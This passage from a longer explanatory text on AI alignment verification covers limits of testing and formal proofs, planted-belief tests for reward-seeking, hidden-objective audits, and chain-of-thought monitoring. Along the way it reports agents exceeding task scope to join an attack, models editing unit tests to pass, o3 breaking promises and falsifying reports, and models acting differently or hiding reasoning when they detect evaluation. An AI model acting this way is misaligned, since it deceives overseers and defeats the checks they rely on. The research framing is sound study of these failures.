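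### Knowing what people intended

A model capable enough to understand people better will not necessarily do what they intend. The instrumental policy also benefits from understanding people, since it has to predict what they will approve.

An incident in July 2026 showed that understanding what is intended may not be enough. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records of OpenAI agents that had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. They report that the agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined because they thought it would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

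A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of what caused its behaviour, so the agents may have had other reasons too. But they had correctly identified the limits of what people wanted from them and exceeded those limits anyway, so more information about what people wanted would probably not have stopped them. Christiano's apple-buying assistant, by contrast, meant well but was wrong about what the employer wanted.

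## What can be proved about a trained policy

The fifth premise is that people can check whether a policy acts as intended. The strongest check would be a proof, like the proof that a sorting program puts every possible list in order. For one kind of agent, a short test is provably enough to check this, but other theorems show that no general method exists. These results are consistent because they make different assumptions about the agent and what the tester can see.

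### A driving test for policies

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test, a small set of questions that a person could put to any agent to find out whether it is aligned. They represent what the tester wants by a reward function. A policy $\pi$ is *ε-aligned* in an environment if, in every situation $s$,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \varepsilon$$

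where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that any policy could expect from $s$ onwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what the tested policy can expect. In other words, the policy's regret must be at most ε wherever it starts. If ε is zero, the policy is exactly aligned.

The words "in every situation" make this a strict standard. Suppose repairing the invoice bug is worth 1, deleting the test is worth 0, and ε is 0.1. An agent that repairs the bug for every customer except one bakery, where it deletes the test, isn't 0.1-aligned. The bounds on training mostly limited average regret, which this one failure would barely raise.

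Brown and colleagues prove that a short test is enough under two assumptions. The agent must be *rational*, meaning it takes only actions that are best by its own reward function. That reward function must also be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows and uses too. The tester can then ask for the weights, ask about the reward or expected future reward in particular situations, or ask which of two courses of action the agent prefers.

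Suppose the features are the number of correct invoices, with weight $w_c$, and the number of edits to the test file, with weight $w_t$. The agent has three options, which the tester ranks from best to worst: repair the calculation, which produces 100 correct invoices; do nothing; and edit the test once. The agent prefers the repair to doing nothing only if $100\,w_c > 0$, and prefers doing nothing to editing the test only if $w_t < 0$. If it agrees with the tester on both, it also prefers the repair to editing the test, so the tester can skip that question. A rational agent that passes will make the repair, whatever its exact weights are.

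The same method applies to larger problems. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy, and the tester drops any inequality that follows from the others. On a grid where a robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, two questions were enough. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues built tests from the preferences of a simulated person whose reward function they knew. The best tests separated aligned reward functions from misaligned ones without error, and one of them had only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was right 72 percent of the time.

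Testing an agent in two environments can provably be enough to verify its alignment in infinitely many others. The tester must be able to build both environments and see the agent's complete policy in each. A rational agent that passes is ε-aligned in every environment with the same possible states and the same reward, even if the available actions and their consequences differ.

The proof relies on the fact that agents with similar rewards must perform similarly. If the agent's reward is within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ of the tester's in every state, the agent loses at most $\varepsilon$. Here $\gamma$ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the two rewards can differ by up to 0.05 in each state.

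### Why a language model doesn't fit

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the tester and the robot use the same features. The invoice agent might also give weight to something that isn't on the tester's list, such as whether anyone is likely to read the code. It could then answer both questions correctly and still edit the test when it expects no one to check. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn the features, and that robots can already detect when their features don't explain a person's input and ask for more. That helps when the robot lacks a feature, but it doesn't help when the tester's list is missing one that the agent uses.

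Language models aren't rational in this sense either. A rational agent never takes an action it ranks below another available one, so a few facts about its reward determine what it does in every situation. A language model samples each word from a distribution that gives almost every word some chance. It has no reward function that a tester could look up, and the implicit reward recovered from DPO only describes how the policy differs from its reference policy.

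A tester can ask a language model for its preferences, but the proof holds only if the answers match what the model does. Christiano's instrumental policy would give whatever answers the tester approves of, and even an honest model might be wrong about its own behaviour.

Testing also requires the tester to have a reward function, or preferences consistent enough for someone to recover one, but much of what people intend is unwritten or undecided. The pilot that reached 72 percent comes closest to that situation among these experiments, but it concerned driving, where most people roughly agree on what counts as bad.

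If the tester can't assume the agent is rational, they can only watch what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a policy that acts at random has some chance of picking the best action every time. For example, an agent that deletes the test once in 10,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without deleting it.

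Developers can read the probability that a language model gives to each possible next token, so they can learn more than they would by watching its behavior. In a small environment, they could verify the policy by checking these probabilities in every situation. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to check.

### What a clean record shows

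Suppose the invoice agent passes 10,000 independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 3 in 10,000. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because an agent that fails more often than this would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial.

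The record is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

The bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials. To reach a bound of one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure. A rate of 3 failures in 10,000 would probably be fine for repairing invoice software, especially if someone reviews the changes, but less acceptable for an agent that can move money. Großmann adds that one failure can affect many other systems if AI agents copy themselves or interact, so a count of separate failures may understate the harm.

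All of this assumes that real use resembles the trials. Suppose 1 percent of real invoices are in foreign currencies and none of the trials were. The agent could fail on all million of those uses and still have a clean record in the trials. Once someone notices the gap, the developer can add foreign invoices to the trials. But adding trials doesn't close the gap if the trials differ from real use by being recognizable as trials.

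### Policies that can tell when they are tested

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability. A policy shows *evaluation awareness* if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as an explicit announcement, a standard prompt format or an unusually tidy set of files. The definition doesn't require any wish to deceive, so it also covers a policy that simply works better with tidy files.

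The main theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Policies can respond to signs of a test.
3. Some pair of policies behaves identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

So no test limited to those situations can show which of the two policies the developer has. The third assumption is very close to this conclusion, and the proof takes only a few lines. The theorem is still a useful reminder that more data of the same kind won't help tell the policies apart. If every trial uses tidy files, another million such trials won't rule out either policy.

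Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One policy always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the safe policy failed 0.009 percent of the time and the risky one 0.008 percent. In real use, the safe policy failed 0.024 percent of the time and the risky one 48.4 percent.

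The same paper gives a limit on how different the behaviour can be. If half of all runs are tests, then for any action,

$$|P(\text{action in a test}) - P(\text{action in use})| \le \sqrt{2I}$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that the policy's observations carry about whether it is in a test. Suppose the best possible guess from those observations is right 60 percent of the time. Then $I$ is 0.02 nats, and the probability of deleting the test can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

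That is a large difference for something as harmful as deleting customer records. Suppose the agent never deletes them in tests, and the developer wants this bound to guarantee that the probability in use is below one in a million. The best guess at whether the agent is in a test or in use could then be right no more than about 50.00005 percent of the time. The observations also include the task, so any ordinary difference between test tasks and real ones can help a policy distinguish them. If testers ask only about invoices and users mostly ask about something else, a policy can tell the two apart almost perfectly, and the bound is useless.

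To show that such policies are possible in practice, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open language model to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was in real use. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model did this perfectly on new prompts. When that information was worded differently, it gave the right label only 16 percent of the time, mostly because it didn't produce a valid label.

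Santos-Grueiro argues that the small amount of training needed to produce this kind of switch is evidence against the idea that training avoids it by favouring simple policies. But the researcher put the switch there on purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary preference training produces. Only experiments can show how often real models behave differently in tests. Santos-Grueiro also says that good behaviour in a test doesn't imply deception and that tests remain useful for finding failures.

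Developers could try to remove the clues. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro trained two open models so that simple classifiers reading their internal states couldn't detect a test under way. The training reduced several kinds of test-dependent behaviour without measurably making the models less useful. But in some cases the behaviour disappeared while the classifiers could still detect the clue, and in others stronger training brought the behaviour back for a while. A more powerful classifier might also find a clue that the simple ones missed. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes test-dependent behaviour harder to learn but can't guarantee that it is gone.

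A tester could also look for differences inside the network, since two policies that act alike in a test may compute their actions differently. This can distinguish the policies only if the tester knows which internal difference to look for.

### Sound, complete and fast

The network is a mathematical function, so a developer who has its weights can try to prove things about it directly instead of relying on trials. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no method of doing this can have three desirable properties at once. The newest version of the paper, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, calls them soundness, completeness and tractability.

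A method is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system. It is *complete* if it certifies every aligned system, over the full range of possible inputs. The first version called this property generality. A method is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal shows that a method can have any two of these:

| Method | What it gives up | Possible result for the invoice agent |
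|---|---|---|
| An exact solver that covers every case | Tractability | The right verdict, long after the company has closed |
| Guaranteed limits on the network's outputs | Completeness | No certificate for an agent that is in fact safe |
| A score from a reward model | Soundness | A certificate for an agent that special-cases tests |

The case against having all three rests on two barriers. The first comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem needs. A sound and complete method always gives the right verdict, but doing so is *NP-hard* for a common type of neural network, even when the property is simple. Each unit in such a network is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Solvers can skip most of these combinations in many cases. But a method that was fast for every network would also give us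 fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling, for which nobody has found a fast general method and most computer scientists think none exists.

Agarwal's second barrier is statistical. A sound method that tests $n$ inputs can't certify some aligned systems, because it can't rule out a failure on an untested input. This argument is much like the one about clean records, and it limits only testers who have to try inputs one at a time. But Agarwal defines a verification method as one that receives the system itself, and a developer with the weights can reason about infinitely many inputs at once.

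Agarwal's own experiment tries to prove that a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units has an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. The method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over a whole region of inputs, without testing individual points. It certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output is at least 0.0002.

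The method falls short because it treats related quantities as if they were independent. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it may give only the bounds −1 and 1 for $x - x$. An exact check would have been easy here, since 32 units can divide a flat square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. Agarwal reports that the network was right on only 95 percent of a grid of points, so it may not have had the property across the whole square. If it didn't, the method was correct not to certify it. The experiment shows how one fast method loses precision, but it isn't evidence that every fast method must fail.

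The trilemma survives this criticism, because the first barrier is enough by itself, provided that NP-hard problems really have no fast general solution.

### Identical behaviour, different alignment

The first version of Agarwal's paper had a third barrier, which the newest version leaves out. It was meant to show that nobody can identify a system's internal goals from its behaviour. The paper defined alignment as a property of what the system computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. It then contradicted this definition by claiming that two systems with the same output for every input could differ in alignment.

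The supporting example was a network in which someone swaps two hidden units along with all their connections. This changes the order of the internal numbers but leaves the output the same for every input, including inputs from new situations. So if the original network never deletes a test, neither does the swapped version.

As evidence, Agarwal cited cases like the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin, but that agent matched a coin-collecting one only on the training levels. Policies can agree on everything anyone has tested and still differ elsewhere. This is a real problem, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers it without depending on any claim about systems that agree everywhere.

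One could instead define alignment by why a system acts as it does, even if the reason never affects any output. This definition is coherent and close to Christiano's, which is based on what a system is trying to do. But a proof that uses this definition can't also rely on theorems about input-output behaviour, as Agarwal's first version tried to.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

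Some researchers make the stronger claim that checking alignment is impossible even with unlimited time. They usually rely on Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which ones may run. One rule forbids opening a safe. Suppose the assistant submits a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program obeys this rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A gatekeeper that could judge every program would have to solve every problem of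 this sort.

The difficulty depends on the rule. If the rule is never to open the safe, anyone who watches a program that breaks it for long enough will see the safe open, but no procedure can confirm every program that obeys the rule. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm every violation either, because a customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle also proves that a time limit makes all these questions answerable, though some programs must be run for almost the whole time allowed.

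*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to future AI systems that can carry out any computation. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could in principle check any one fixed finite system. Agarwal's first version also applies the theorem to today's language models, but it relies on results about idealised models, such as those with unlimited precision. Real models run on finite hardware, so Gumbau Mezquita's exception applies to them, although searching $10^{5000}$ prompts is impractical. The theorem is more relevant to the code that a coding agent writes, which can be almost any program.

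More importantly, Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while developers choose which programs to build. A program with no access to the safe can't open it, and a gatekeeper can check that without solving any puzzles. If the invoice agent runs under an account that can't change the test file, the developer can establish from the file permissions, without understanding the network, that the agent won't edit or delete the test.

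Pérez-Acle reaches the compatible conclusion that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the impossibility was not typical and depended on programs designed to cause trouble. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verifier will fail to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough. It recommends that each case come with its own proof, so that the verifier only has to check it.

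Melo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI systems to designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system the AI might turn itself into, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for judging all self-modifying systems, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. Suppose an assistant rewrites its own greeting every night, but can make payments only through a separate program that it can't alter and that blocks anything over 100 euros. The payment limit holds even though the assistant never stops changing.

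However, developers don't build the policy this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour scores well, but it doesn't supply the reasons a proof would need to show that the behaviour is good. So the reply works well for restrictions around a policy but much less well for the network inside them. For example, file permissions can stop the agent from deleting the test but can't make it repair the calculation.

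### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness means that no known method is fast for every network, but a developer needs to verify only one, which may still be feasible. Agarwal describes exact solvers as practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers, but leaves open how much anyone could verify about a large language model. Großmann accepts that the hardness results concern worst cases and don't rule out success in restricted settings, but thinks worst cases are the right standard for anyone who promises general guarantees. That seems fair, although most developers would accept weaker guarantees.

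Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that worst cases are normal for advanced AI, because a powerful optimiser searches for loopholes and extreme situations. Good performance in typical situations therefore offers little reassurance.

Yao's reply is a good argument against relying on average test scores, but it confuses two kinds of worst case. An optimiser may seek out unusual *inputs*, such as an obscure tax rule, whereas the hardness results are about unusual *networks*, which are difficult to analyse on any input. A policy doesn't become harder to analyse by looking for tax loopholes. The reply would apply if someone were deliberately making the network hard to check, such as an attacker hiding a backdoor or an AI system designing a successor to get past inspection.

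### A proof needs something to prove

Two limits remain despite these objections. First, a finite number of trials can't show that a policy never fails, and trials alone give no guarantee about conditions that the policy can distinguish from a test. Second, probably no fast method gives the right verdict on every network. Neither limit prevents developers from proving that a particular system has a particular property, if they can state the property precisely.

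Nobody has such a statement for intent. Brown and colleagues start from the tester's reward function, and Pérez-Acle starts from rules like "never open the safe". Agarwal's theorems assume a formal measure of alignment, though the first version of the paper says that no agreed measure exists and that calling a system "99% aligned" is therefore meaningless. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann similarly points out that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the model.

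Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties they have given up, what the claim covers, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal notes that this result came from an internal set of test prompts and does not bound the model's behaviour on other prompts.

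Suppose the developer had a perfect verifier that could instantly answer any precise question about the invoice agent. The developer could ask whether the agent ever edits the test file, or whether its repaired software always adds 20 percent tax. If the verifier proved that the software always adds 20 percent, and the tax rate then rose to 22 percent, the proof would still be valid but every invoice would be wrong. To ask whether the agent does what the developer intends, someone would have to write down the intent completely, including what should happen in cases the developer has never considered. Anyone who could do that could have written the reward function by hand, and developers turned to human judgements because they couldn't write one.

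## Tests that try to find out what a policy is aiming at

Developers who lack a complete statement of their intent can still run a narrower test of whether a model serves the people who built it or the *grader*, the program that scores its work during training. Like Christiano's intended and instrumental policies, these two kinds of model usually look the same, because developers try to build graders that reward what they want.

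Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separate the two by changing what a model believes about each party and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method uses a choice that hardly matters, because a Python program can build the same list with an explicit loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The researchers make two copies of a model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both then do programming tasks that mention neither preference. If the model aims to satisfy the grader, the first copy will write more comprehensions than the second. If it aims to satisfy users, the first copy will write fewer, and if it aims to satisfy neither, the copies will write much the same code.

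The copies learn these beliefs from about 9,200 invented documents, half about each party. The documents include style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, all written as if the preference were common knowledge. None shows an AI model acting on the preference, because a copy might then simply imitate that model.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take much less work, but the model might not believe them or might recognise a test. In one of the team's examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal to users but was meant to please the graders. Ward and colleagues' guarantees have the same weakness.

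### Why a belief about the grader isn't enough

The team first tried changing one belief at a time. Suppose the invoice agent learns only that the grader prefers comprehensions, and starts writing them. It may want the grader's approval, or it may be writing them for the users because it assumes that a sensible company's grader rewards what users like.

Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer* and ran into it in practice. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the measurement couldn't show which party the model served.

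Putting the parties in conflict removes the ambiguity. An agent that thinks users want loops can't be writing comprehensions to please them. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

where $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To average over different habits and tasks, the team replaces each share with the logarithm of its odds, because a habit that already appears in 98 percent of programs has almost no room to grow.

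### Models with a known aim

To check the method, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test always identified which party a version had been trained to please. In the version trained to please the grader, the share of comprehensions was 81 percentage points higher when they matched the grader's preferences but not users' than in the reverse case.

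The version trained to please users scored slightly on the grader's side in the three other kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and learned this persona least well. That's plausible, since the training did move the gap towards users. But it also means that a single reading near zero is weak evidence of whom a model serves, and that comparing versions of the same model is safer.

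Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks with unit tests as the only reward, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files, much like the agent that cheats on the invoice test. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another company's model, the average shift rose from 2 points in the original to 15 in the version that cheated.

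A model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to change how it builds lists, so the result suggests a broader interest in what the grader rewards rather than a narrow habit. The difference between the models also fits what Redwood's researchers noticed during training, when gpt-oss-120b reasoned about reward more openly than Kimi did.

### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

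The team then tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whether the other party was users, the leadership or EU law. Contests that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to beliefs about everyone. The growth was uneven, and on tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17 percent.

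Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the test on honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant it the necessary permissions only if it promises never to use the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which each version made the promise and broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
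|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking a promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise in both conditions, and one that served the leadership would have broken it more often in the second.

The late version broke its promise about as often in the first condition as it had before reading any documents, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty had hardly any effect. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The early version broke its promise less often in both conditions than it had before reading the documents, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty. The difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone.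 A second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

### What the copies remember

All this depends on the copies recalling the right beliefs at the right time. Every version of o3 recalled them well when asked directly but seldom mentioned them during a task. On ten of the coding tasks, even among the 20 percent of answers with the longest reasoning, the early version mentioned a relevant preference about 1 percent of the time and the late version about 11 percent.

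The late version may seem more focused on the grader only because it recalls more. To check this, the team kept only the answers whose reasoning stated at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew overall, but on each of those ten tasks the filter left at most 1.1 percent of the early version's answers, and on several it left none.

The filter also lets through answers in which the model recalls only the grader's preference. In one transcript, the late version remembered that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. Such a model might assume that everyone likes single quotes, which would again be belief transfer.

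The version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased the leadership also had uneven recall. After learning both sets of beliefs, it recalled the EU law's preference only 27 percent of the time, even when asked directly, but it did so every time after training on the documents about the law alone. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign of whom the model serves, since a model would naturally recall the preferences it aims to satisfy. They may be right, but the test would then measure a mixture of whose preferences a model favors and whose it recalls.

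The test also relies on altered copies of the model, while its conclusions are about the original. The team didn't compare the two broadly on unrelated tasks. It did search about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were planted, and found one, though more capable models may be harder to fool.

The evidence that reward-seeking grew comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, which are very different from an agent working unsupervised for a week. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a result of zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up failed. This makes the failed replication on Olmo 3 hard to interpret.

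### Audits that start without a hypothesis

The contrast covers only the parties that the tester has thought of. If the invoice agent secretly favoured one software supplier, documents about graders and users would not reveal it.

In an *alignment audit*, a more open-ended test, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to find out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues developed some of the auditing techniques in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied these and others to 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026).

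Each model started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from 40,000 documents that described it. Further training made the models less likely to admit the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target, wrote up to 25,000 tokens of its own and then listed ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

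| What the auditor could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations from an automated tool with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it could neglect a tool, miss the useful evidence among the noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a guess. Different tools also suited different behaviours. With the standard scenarios, the auditor found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a hidden concern with animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using chat alone.

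How the target had learned its behaviour mattered even more. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It brought only modest gains on models trained on demonstrations, and those gains largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. Reinforcement learning, like training on demonstrations, shapes behaviour directly, so the results for the demonstration-trained models are probably the better guide to a reward-seeking policy.

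An audit that finds a hidden behaviour shows that there is more to the model than its pleasant answers in ordinary chat, but an audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no such behaviour. Suppose half of all models had a hidden behaviour of this sort, and the best method found it 58 percent of the time with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance that the model had one would fall only from 50 to 30 percent.

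These tests were also easier than a real audit. The auditor knew that there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A company auditing its own model has neither advantage. The tests also assume that a behaviour planted on purpose looks like one that arises by accident, and nobody can be sure of that yet.

### Readings from inside the network

Some of the auditor's tools read the target's *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate stayed at around 34 percent for those that had learned from demonstrations.

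Activations have been more useful to researchers who already know what they are looking for. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from activations. Højmark and colleagues collect several such results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, an internal monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented easy-to-cheat tasks differently from other tasks, and the difference grew during training.

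That shows a model can take the grader into account without mentioning it. But a model could also notice that a task is easy to cheat on and not act on it, so Anthropic also altered Fable 5's activations to counteract its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

It's less clear that the model was doing something bad. A conscientious programmer also uses knowledge of what the tests check, and would presumably score lower without it. The experiment also assumes that the researchers have found the network's concept of a grader, not a similar one such as "the requirements of the task", and that altering this concept changes nothing else. Combining the experiment with opposite beliefs about the grader and the developer would test more directly what the model is aiming at.

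### What models write while they reason

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can be very frank. As the late version of o3 prepared to break its promise to the supervisor, it wrote "This is explicit deception". Reasoning like this rules out innocent explanations for an action, such as the model having forgotten the promise or misunderstood the tool.

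A transcript with no reasoning about graders is less informative. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least 7 percent of each version's transcripts must have contained such actions without the reasoning.

There is still a good case for reading models' reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an evaluation of several methods presented in 2026, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, gives another reason for confidence, because if a model can't easily control its reasoning, the text is more likely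 to reflect what produced the answer.

That confidence has since weakened. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that oversight relies on were getting worse. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some had declined faster than the institute expected.

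凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, but OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

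AI progress seems to be the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. UK AISI still considers this monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

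Even honest text can be hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe how o3's vocabulary drifted during reinforcement learning. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever might be scoring the model from outside the scenario. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this change. A monitor that searched for "grader" or "reward" would have missed these passages.

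A fall in suspicious reasoning is also ambiguous. In the test with the regulatory reports, the late version of o3 reasoned about oversight outside the scenario in 54.9 percent of samples and acted badly in 95.2 percent. For the released model, which had been through safety training, the figures were 2.7 and 0.7 percent. The training may have given o3 better reasons to be honest, or it may have taught o3 to stop writing about oversight. Giving two copies of the released model opposite beliefs could help distinguish these explanations, because that test doesn't depend on what a model writes. However, Højmark and colleagues used it only on versions without safety training.

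### Tests that models recognise

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about reward or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. Evaluation awareness is one form. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. The training included no alignment tests, so o3 hadn't learned to recognise them through practice.

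The tendency also depended on what was at stake. In one scenario, o3 learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. Signs of awareness in its reasoning increased over training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

More recent figures are higher. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release UK AISI test. Such reasoning appears to be rare in real use. OpenAI's staff confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT's answers. These counts include only what the models wrote and reviewers confirmed, so they aren't directly comparable with the test results. Still, the large difference suggests that models can often tell a test from ordinary work,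 and good test results guarantee the least when models can do this.

Noticing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its constitution, so the important measure is how much behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which audit transcripts are scored from 1 to 10 using readings from inside the model. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

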